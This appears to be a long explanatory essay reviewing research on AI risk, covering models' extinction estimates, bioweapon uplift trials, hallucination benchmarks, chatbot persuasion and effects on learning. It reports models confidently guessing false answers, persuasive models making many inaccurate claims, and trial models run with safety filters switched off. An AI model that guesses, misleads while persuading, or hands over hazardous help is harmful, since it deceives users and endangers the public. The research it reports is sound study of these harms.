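In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk prompted 241 language models from 33 developers, five times each, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The average estimate was 10.2 per cent, and estimates for 90 per cent of the models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Their median estimate was 5 per cent, and 90 per cent of them gave estimates between 0 and 70 per cent.

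Because models can share the same errors, agreement among 241 of them is weaker evidence than it looks. They had read much the same text, including published estimates by experts, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to experts, researchers, surveys or the like. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent opinions a group is worth:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

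The opinions of 241 models would count as 241 independent opinions if the models' errors were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.5, a figure invented for illustration, they would count as about two. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, which is harder to explain as copying. A typical model that cost 3 cents per million word fragments of input gave 7.0 per cent, while one that cost $16 gave 13.2 per cent. Expensive models tend to be more capable, and Kauk considers whether their estimates might reflect information about their own abilities. His data cannot show this, since capable models may have been trained on different text. He suggests training models without the published estimates and asking them again.

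### Forecasts that met their results

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had an unusual chance to compare predictions about AI and biological weapons with the outcome of a trial. The nonprofit Active Site was testing whether language models help novices with laboratory work relevant to making a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three of the trial's main tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

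The median forecast was a success rate of 12 per cent for novices who had only the internet and 27 per cent for those who also had language models. The trial found no clear benefit from the models. The actual rates were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The 30 superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 per cent without models and 16 per cent with them. The 17 virologists did worst, at 30 and 40 per cent, and the 30 biosecurity experts were in between. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard their skills were to learn. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, and the differences between them could be partly luck.

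The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. The median estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

There are good reasons for such a small change. The definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which have nothing to do with novices, and the trial used models from mid-2025. The forecasters did treat novices' skill as relevant, since they raised their median to 0.7 per cent when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with models and 5 per cent without. The outbreak forecast is still hard to check, because a 2028 without an outbreak would be nearly as consistent with 0.7 per cent as with 0.2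 per cent.

Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard that month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

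Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, but only slightly.

The two kinds of mistake are compatible, because a model can improve quickly at problems with definite answers while a beginner in the lab still contaminates the cells. Company leaders have therefore earned some trust when they predict what their next model will be able to do, but less when they predict its effects on the world.

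Among the tournament's participants, accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. The tournament therefore doesn't support the inference that the superforecasters' estimates of extinction are also too low, even though experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe more likely. Neither side can use its record on those questions as evidence that it is right about extinction.

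### Are the warnings marketing?

Because these estimates rest on judgment, critics examine the motives of the people who make them. According to Wennerberg, Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products sound powerful and everyday harms seem minor. Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times found a possible example in September 2026, when reporters obtained Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the public. In it, the company warned that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Hiltzik suggested that Anthropic might have been prudently acknowledging a fear its chief executive had already expressed, "doom-bragging" about the power of its product, or trying to divert attention from an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion.

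The prospectus is weak evidence for the second and third explanations. Companies selling shares in the United States have to disclose serious risks, and investors can sue over omissions. A warning about extinction would also do little to hide a loss that the same document reports.

Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, argued that same month that the warnings were terrible marketing because they encouraged politicians to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just when AI companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The post said that the company had no plan for controlling its future product, which is unlikely to have been meant to attract investors.

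This argument doesn't entirely rule out marketing as a motive, because a marketing campaign can backfire, and a warning that hurts the industry may still help the one company that appears most careful. Big Technology adds that employees who speak out can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Coxon denied that the fears were a stunt. In the posts announcing his resignation, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound measured in the press but express fear in private. Outsiders can't check those private conversations.

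If the fear of extinction were mainly a sales technique, it should be rare among people with nothing to sell. But Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and the 1,321 researchers in Kauk's comparison gave a median estimate of 5 per cent in a survey. Marketing may well influence how companies phrase and time their statements, but it doesn't explain well why so many researchers are worried. Huang, who dismisses Hinton's estimate, also has a commercial interest, because he sells the chips that AI companies would stop buying in a long pause.

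### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Hiltzik makes the same complaint. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. The complaint assumes that concern about one danger reduces concern about another, an assumption researchers can test.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses beforehand and randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to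 human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

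In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce this drop and found a change of +0.11, indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

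The experiments measured how a few headlines affected people's opinions immediately afterwards. A person can rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, but a newspaper has limited space and a parliament has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. Answering it would require tracking budgets, bills and news coverage over months like September 2026.

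Campaigners have struggled to hold people's attention with warnings of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued, partly from tests of campaign messages, that such warnings had not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Ten months later, Coxon's posts did set off a political debate, but Axios noted that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before then.

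## Experiments on whether language models help people make biological weapons

Forecasters can only estimate whether a language model would help someone make a biological weapon, but researchers can test parts of the question. Amodei's argument about weapons assumes that a capable model could guide a person of average ability through the whole process. Researchers can't test that directly, because making a weapon's components to prove it would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. They use stand-ins instead, such as growing a harmless virus, writing a plan or answering difficult questions about virology.

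### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than without one. To measure it, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one that can use language models and the internet and one that can use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and the researchers compare their success rates.

Researchers assign volunteers to groups at random because this tends to spread able people evenly, especially when the groups are large. If volunteers could choose their group, the more able ones might prefer the models, and the researchers would mistake the volunteers' ability for the models' help. The comparison group gets the internet because a would-be attacker has it too. The difference between the groups' results is therefore an estimate of what the model adds, which is the change in probability in the formula for marginal risk.

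### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of this kind, whose outcome the forecasters tried to predict, took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. They came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions.

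The participants attempted five tasks, three of which formed the core of the process for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. Each participant had a goal and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out what to do and which materials to use. They could try as often as they liked. The 77 people in one group could consult the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use search engines, textbooks and videos, but software blocked their access to language models. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

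Four people with models completed all three core tasks, as did five people without them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
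| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main comparison in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

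### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the completion of the core tasks. It is easy to read this as proof that the models were useless, but the numbers are too small to show that. The risk ratio compares the two success rates:

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean that the models made no difference, so at face value they made success 21 per cent less likely. But only nine people across both groups succeeded. If two more people in the group with models had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 and the models would have appeared to help.

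The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is "not significant" because this range includes 1, which means no effect. But the range also includes effects large enough to matter, since the models could have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The trial was so imprecise because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, and the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed were also too optimistic. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

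The other results suggest that the models helped a little. People with models did better at keeping cells alive, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). They also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because someone who reaches the fourth step of a task has necessarily completed the first three. But it suggests that the models helped people to get started and to get further before they failed.

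Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The analysis gives about an 85 per cent chance that access helps at all. It deserves less weight than the main comparison because Hong and colleagues devised it after seeing the results, but it uses much more of the data.

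Models from mid-2025 probably gave novices a modest benefit, and a large one is improbable. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without models and 2.62 times as many succeed with them, the top of the interval, about five in six would still fail. A modest increase can still matter if a single success could kill thousands of people, because marginal risk also depends on severity.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss the fact that some novices made a virus at all. He is right, but five of the nine who completed the core tasks had no language model. Their success is evidence about the danger that the internet already poses, which a comparison between the groups doesn't measure.

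### Much larger effects on paper

Language models made a much bigger difference when the work took place entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of problems relevant to biological weapons to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval lies well above 1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The models had their normal safeguards, but 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

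The multiplier sounds more alarming than the scores behind it. *Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter's critique of the study, reports accuracy of about 5 per cent without models and 17 per cent with them. Novices with models were therefore still usually wrong, and the ratio of these rounded figures is nearer 3.4. The design was also weaker than Active Site's. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without models, while 47 people with scientific training were each assigned to one condition for longer tasks that involved programming. Much of the evidence therefore comes from only ten people, although the participants answered many questions.

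Zhang and colleagues also had expert results for four of the tests, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On one test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices with models scored 28 per cent and leading experts 22 per cent, according to Hindustan Times. This doesn't mean the novices were better virologists, because the experts had no language model, had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and took the test in a format that required them to pick out every correct statement.

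Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the same virology test, recent models scored between 55 and 61 per cent without human help. Many novices evidently failed to get the best answers out of the models, or received good answers and rejected them.

Anthropic (2026) tested people with much more training, in an evaluation of its model Claude Mythos Preview. It gave biologists with doctorates, but no expertise in weapons, 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards, and six had only the internet. Graders marked the plans out of 96 points. The biologists with the model earned an average of 64% of the points, compared with 37% for those without it.

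A plan can score well and still be useless, because the points only measure how much of the work someone got right. The graders also looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the whole procedure. Plans written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of these on average, and the best contained two. Anthropic's biologists improved their scores, but none of them produced a complete plan or one that could have succeeded. Even with a perfect plan, they would still have had to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic says is difficult for experts too.

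Written tests are also becoming less informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of this kind, so it is hard to tell from the scores which new model would be more useful to an attacker.

### Unskilled hands, wrong advice and mistakes nobody noticed

The obvious explanation for the difference between written tests and laboratory work is that novices lack manual skill. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, which people learn by practising or by watching someone who knows how. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model. A video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text.

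But the results don't fit this explanation very well. Keeping cells alive was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people without models managed it, and it was the task on which models seemed to help most. People with models did slightly worse than those without at assembling DNA, which includes a stage that can be done entirely on a computer. Written tests suggested that models would be most useful at that stage.

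Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, investigated this task for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND. They compared participants' conversations with the models with the laboratory notebooks. Of the 60 people in the group with models who had requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several materials, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right materials with the wrong method.

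That left 29 people whose approach could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count. Bad advice had stopped many participants before their manual skill could make a difference.

Forty-one per cent is probably too high for novices in general. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and some of those who chose wrongly would have failed in the laboratory anyway. The reanalysis also doesn't show that better advice would have put the group with models far ahead, since people with only the internet requested the right materials at a similar rate. It does show that lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than many readers of the original trial assumed.

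The participants could not easily detect the bad advice. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". An experienced biologist might have noticed the mistakes but would also have needed less help. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, makes the same point about anyone who relies on a model for expertise they lack.

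Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without models became more convinced that they were missing out. Heavier users were not clearly more successful than light users, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a benefit. Two in five participants with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, so some of them may have missed available help.

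Biologists with doctorates had some of the same trouble in a second test, in which Anthropic asked ten of them to use Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders found that the model sometimes elaborated on an unworkable idea instead of challenging it, and they judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Specialists in virology and weapons defence did better, and most of them produced plans with only narrow gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have, which fits the view that users need some expertise to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

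Which of these obstacles mattered most affects how long the results of the Active Site trial will remain a good guide. Better models won't improve users' manual skills, but they can give fewer wrong answers, which makes it less important that users can spot mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, though a correct answer is only one step towards success in the lab.

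### Newer models, experts and teams

No published trial on the scale of Active Site's has tested novices in a laboratory with the models of late 2026, so the companies rely mainly on expert judgment and computer-based tests. Anthropic treats Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, as able to help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. It thinks the model without safeguards could also significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapon.

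Outsiders can't fully check such judgments. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which covers the next version, agrees that the model probably remains below that higher threshold. But it notes that the assessment may have relied on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of these risks. Experts who can identify a dangerous answer still have to guess what someone else could do with it.

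It is also unclear how much models help experts, because Anthropic tested biologists' plans without asking anyone to carry them out. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees might gain more from models than novices do. They already have practical skills and can reject some bad advice. But they also have less to learn, so models might improve their results only slightly, even if they came much closer than novices to a working weapon. A trial would have to report how many succeeded as well as how much the models helped.

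A trial with experts would be difficult because they differ so much in skill. In a discussion of *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay about the Active Site trial, one reader suggested that randomly assigning about 100 experts could solve this. It would be hard to recruit that many busy specialists for several weeks of laboratory work.

Active Site's participants also worked alone, and software blocked their email and messaging. A real group could divide the work between someone who is good with computers and someone with laboratory experience, and its members could catch one another's mistakes. A model might help such a group more than it helps any one member, or it might add little because the members already have the necessary skills between them. The existing trials don't show which is more likely.

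Some parts of making a weapon are missing from all the published experiments. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and its participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one virus through the entire process. According to Hindustan Times, no public study has shown whether AI helps people to make a dangerous pathogen, or to keep production going long enough to make a weapon at scale. The trial's 5 or 6 per cent success rate is therefore not an estimate of a terrorist's chances, because a terrorist would have to do more but might also have longer than eight weeks.

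Active Site plans to repeat its trial, and in spring 2026 Torres expected a follow-up later that year. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. Righetti writes in *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that a team of four took more than a year to prepare the first trial. He blames this more on a shortage of people who can organise such trials than on a shortage of money, and thinks later trials can be faster. In the six months between the end of the first trial and the publication of its results, companies released four new leading models with better biological abilities.

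## Experiments on false answers, persuasion, learning and emotional dependence

More than a billion people use chatbots, often to check a fact, ask about a symptom, do homework or have some company. These uses are easier to study than weapons development, because volunteers can do the real task instead of a harmless substitute. But the harm to each person is usually small, so researchers need large groups to detect it.

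### How often models guess

A model that doesn't know a fact can still make up a plausible answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a test of how often this happens. Their company, Artificial Analysis, runs it on new models. The current version has 3,000 short factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, most of which only a specialist could answer. The model can't search the web, and it is told to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. Another language model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

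The test's main measure of false answers is

Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

In October 2026 this rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November the rate was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

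The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of over 50% therefore doesn't mean that more than half of what it writes is false. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a rate of 11%, answered 58 of every 100 questions correctly. Eleven per cent of the remaining 42 is 4.6, so fewer than five of its 100 responses were false. In the other 37 or so cases, it gave a partial answer or declined to answer.

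Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also lists a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The figures marked "about" in the table can be calculated using this score.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
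| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct and the most incorrect answers of the four. Someone who intends to check every answer might prefer it, while someone who can't check might be safer with Argon, which left about half the questions without a full answer. Even a very knowledgeable model can have a very high hallucination rate. If it answered 98 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly at the other two, its rate would be 100 per cent.

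None of these figures measures how often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use. Most people ask easier questions, and most chatbots can look things up. But people rarely tell a chatbot that they would prefer no answer to a wrong one.

Jackson and colleagues, following earlier research, attribute much of the guessing to the way developers test models. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, a guess is worth 0.2 points on average and silence is worth 0. If the test also deducts a point for a wrong answer, the guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, and silence is better. Most tests are of the first kind, so developers who train models to score well on them end up with models that guess.

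The low rates of Google's models show that developers can greatly reduce guessing. Models have also improved quickly overall. The best net score rose from 4.8 among 36 models in November 2025 to 54 a year later, although Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy.

### Medical advice from a model that knows the answer

A model that can give the right answer can still fail to help its user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, drawn from ten scenarios, and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source and mostly used search engines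 or health websites.

When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition more often.

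The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. Participants often left out important details or got them wrong, and the models sometimes gave misleading information, according to Nature Asia (2026). Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, a life-threatening emergency. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In many conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the user left it out of the final answer.

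This resembles what Zhang and colleagues found in virology, where novices using models scored lower than the models did alone. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with patients simulated by a language model, but the results did not predict how real people would do. So a developer can't establish that a medical chatbot is safe by testing it on simulated patients.

Participants with chatbots chose a course of action about as well as those without, so the trial found little added risk in the decision people most need to get right. It gives stronger reason to doubt that chatbots improve on a search engine than to think they make that decision worse. But all three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users. The participants were also imagining an illness. A person in real pain knows more about the symptoms than a written scenario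 can convey, but may be too frightened to describe them clearly.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Persuasion experiments test whether a model can change people's minds. The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in Science in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most of them then discussed it with a model that argued for one side. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues.

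Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving models information about the participant added less than one point to the average shift in opinion, although many people fear that chatbots will persuade by using what they know about each user. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Extra training aimed at persuasion had a larger effect, making models up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to supply many facts and pieces of evidence, which made models up to 27 per cent more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade.

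In one comparison, talking with GPT-4o changed opinions about 40 per cent more than reading a short persuasive message it had written. The ability to reply therefore also seems to make a model more persuasive, even when it has no prior information about the person.

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. When they told a version of GPT-4o to focus on giving information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. David Rand, one of the senior authors, suggests that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and nearly a third of its claims were inaccurate.

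Persuasion is not in itself a harm, since teachers and campaigners do it all the time. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand, people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and conversations with a chatbot reduced that belief by about 20 per cent. The effect lasted at least two months. The harm in Hackenburg's results comes from the false claims, and from the possibility that one company or government could use the same method on millions of people so that they hear only one side.

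Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change voters' support for real candidates in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Nature, 2025). About two months before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people talked with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The researchers describe this as roughly four times the effect of political adverts tested in the two previous elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

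Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants) moved opponents by around 10 points. Lin and colleagues also found that models were much less persuasive when they could not use facts. In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

### From paid participants to voters

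These experiments measure the effect of a political conversation with a chatbot on people who were paid to have one. Most voters would have to choose to. If 2 per cent of Trump voters did so (an invented figure), the average shift among all Trump voters would be 3.9 × 0.02, or 0.08 points. Those 2 per cent might also differ from the rest. Some may seek out arguments for the other side because they are already wavering, and others may have firm opinions and ask the chatbot for reasons to keep them.

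A shift on the scale also does not necessarily change a vote. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will almost certainly still vote for the opponent. The effect also fades, though in Hackenburg's study between 36 and 42 per cent of it remained after a month, which is quite durable for a conversation of about ten minutes. Real voters would also hear rival campaigns during that month.

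In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the difficulty of reaching voters. Once people were paying attention, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign adverts. Using simulations, they estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with about $100 with traditional methods. But they found traditional campaigning much easier to expand, because it doesn't need voters to agree to a conversation.

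A company that already has hundreds of millions of users would not face that obstacle. If it gave its chatbot a political bias, the arguments would reach people who had only asked it to explain a new tax. The experiments can't show how strong this effect would be, because their models argued openly for one side in a single conversation. A mild bias in everyday answers might change opinions less in each conversation but be repeated for years. Finding out whether chatbots have already changed the outcome of an election would require voting data.

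In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to influence them. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the human persuaders by about 8. This result bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

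Quiz takers lost money by believing Claude, so the result counts against the prediction. But it doesn't refute the prediction, because the human persuaders could earn bonuses but were not trained salespeople, and people may be easier to persuade about a quiz question than about their savings.

### Practising with a chatbot

Chatbots can also do harm by giving correct answers to users who are supposed to learn how to find them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish secondary school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). They randomly assigned whole classes to three ways of practising mathematics. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another could also use a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third used a version instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers helped write those instructions, which also contained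 the correct solutions and common mistakes.

During practice, pupils with the standard chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with only books, and pupils with the tutor version scored 127 per cent higher. All of them then took an exam without help. Pupils who had practised with the standard chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used only books, while those who had used the tutor version did about as well as the books-only group.

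The 17 per cent is a relative difference. The questions were hard and the average score was low, so the difference amounted to roughly five points out of 100. That is a noticeable loss after four 90-minute sessions, though the study can't show what would have happened over a whole school year. Pupils might have fallen further behind, or learned from a bad exam result to use the chatbot differently.

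Pupils with the standard chatbot may have learned less because many of them, as their messages show, simply asked for the answer. They did not think they had learned less than the others. The standard chatbot was right only about half the time on these problems, and a current model would give better answers. That might make the problem worse, because pupils would have even less reason to work through a solution themselves.

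Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming tool that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the developers with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, and those without it scored 67 per cent. The developers with the assistant finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

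Some developers who had the assistant still did well, especially those who asked it to explain how things worked. Those who left the programming to it mostly did badly. This fits the result in Turkey, but Shen and Tamkin did not randomly assign people to these habits. The developers who asked for explanations may already have been more curious, and would perhaps have learned more anyway.

*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared a specially designed AI tutor with well-taught physics classes at Harvard. Each of the 194 students took one lesson in each format. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. They took the tests straight after the lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered at the end of the course. Bastani's exam also came soon after practice, so timing doesn't explain why that study found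 a loss and this one a gain. The design of the chatbots and what the researchers compared them with are more likely reasons.

Evidence that chatbots weaken critical thinking in general is much thinner. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into thinking critically about their tasks. But the study relied on people's own descriptions of their thinking, and checking less may be sensible when a tool is reliable at the task.

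The better-known *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT had weaker connections between brain regions, and many couldn't quote from the essay they had just finished. This is good evidence that they were less involved in the writing, but not that ChatGPT causes lasting brain damage, as some headlines suggested. Only 18 people returned for the last session, in which participants switched methods.

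### Four weeks with a chatbot

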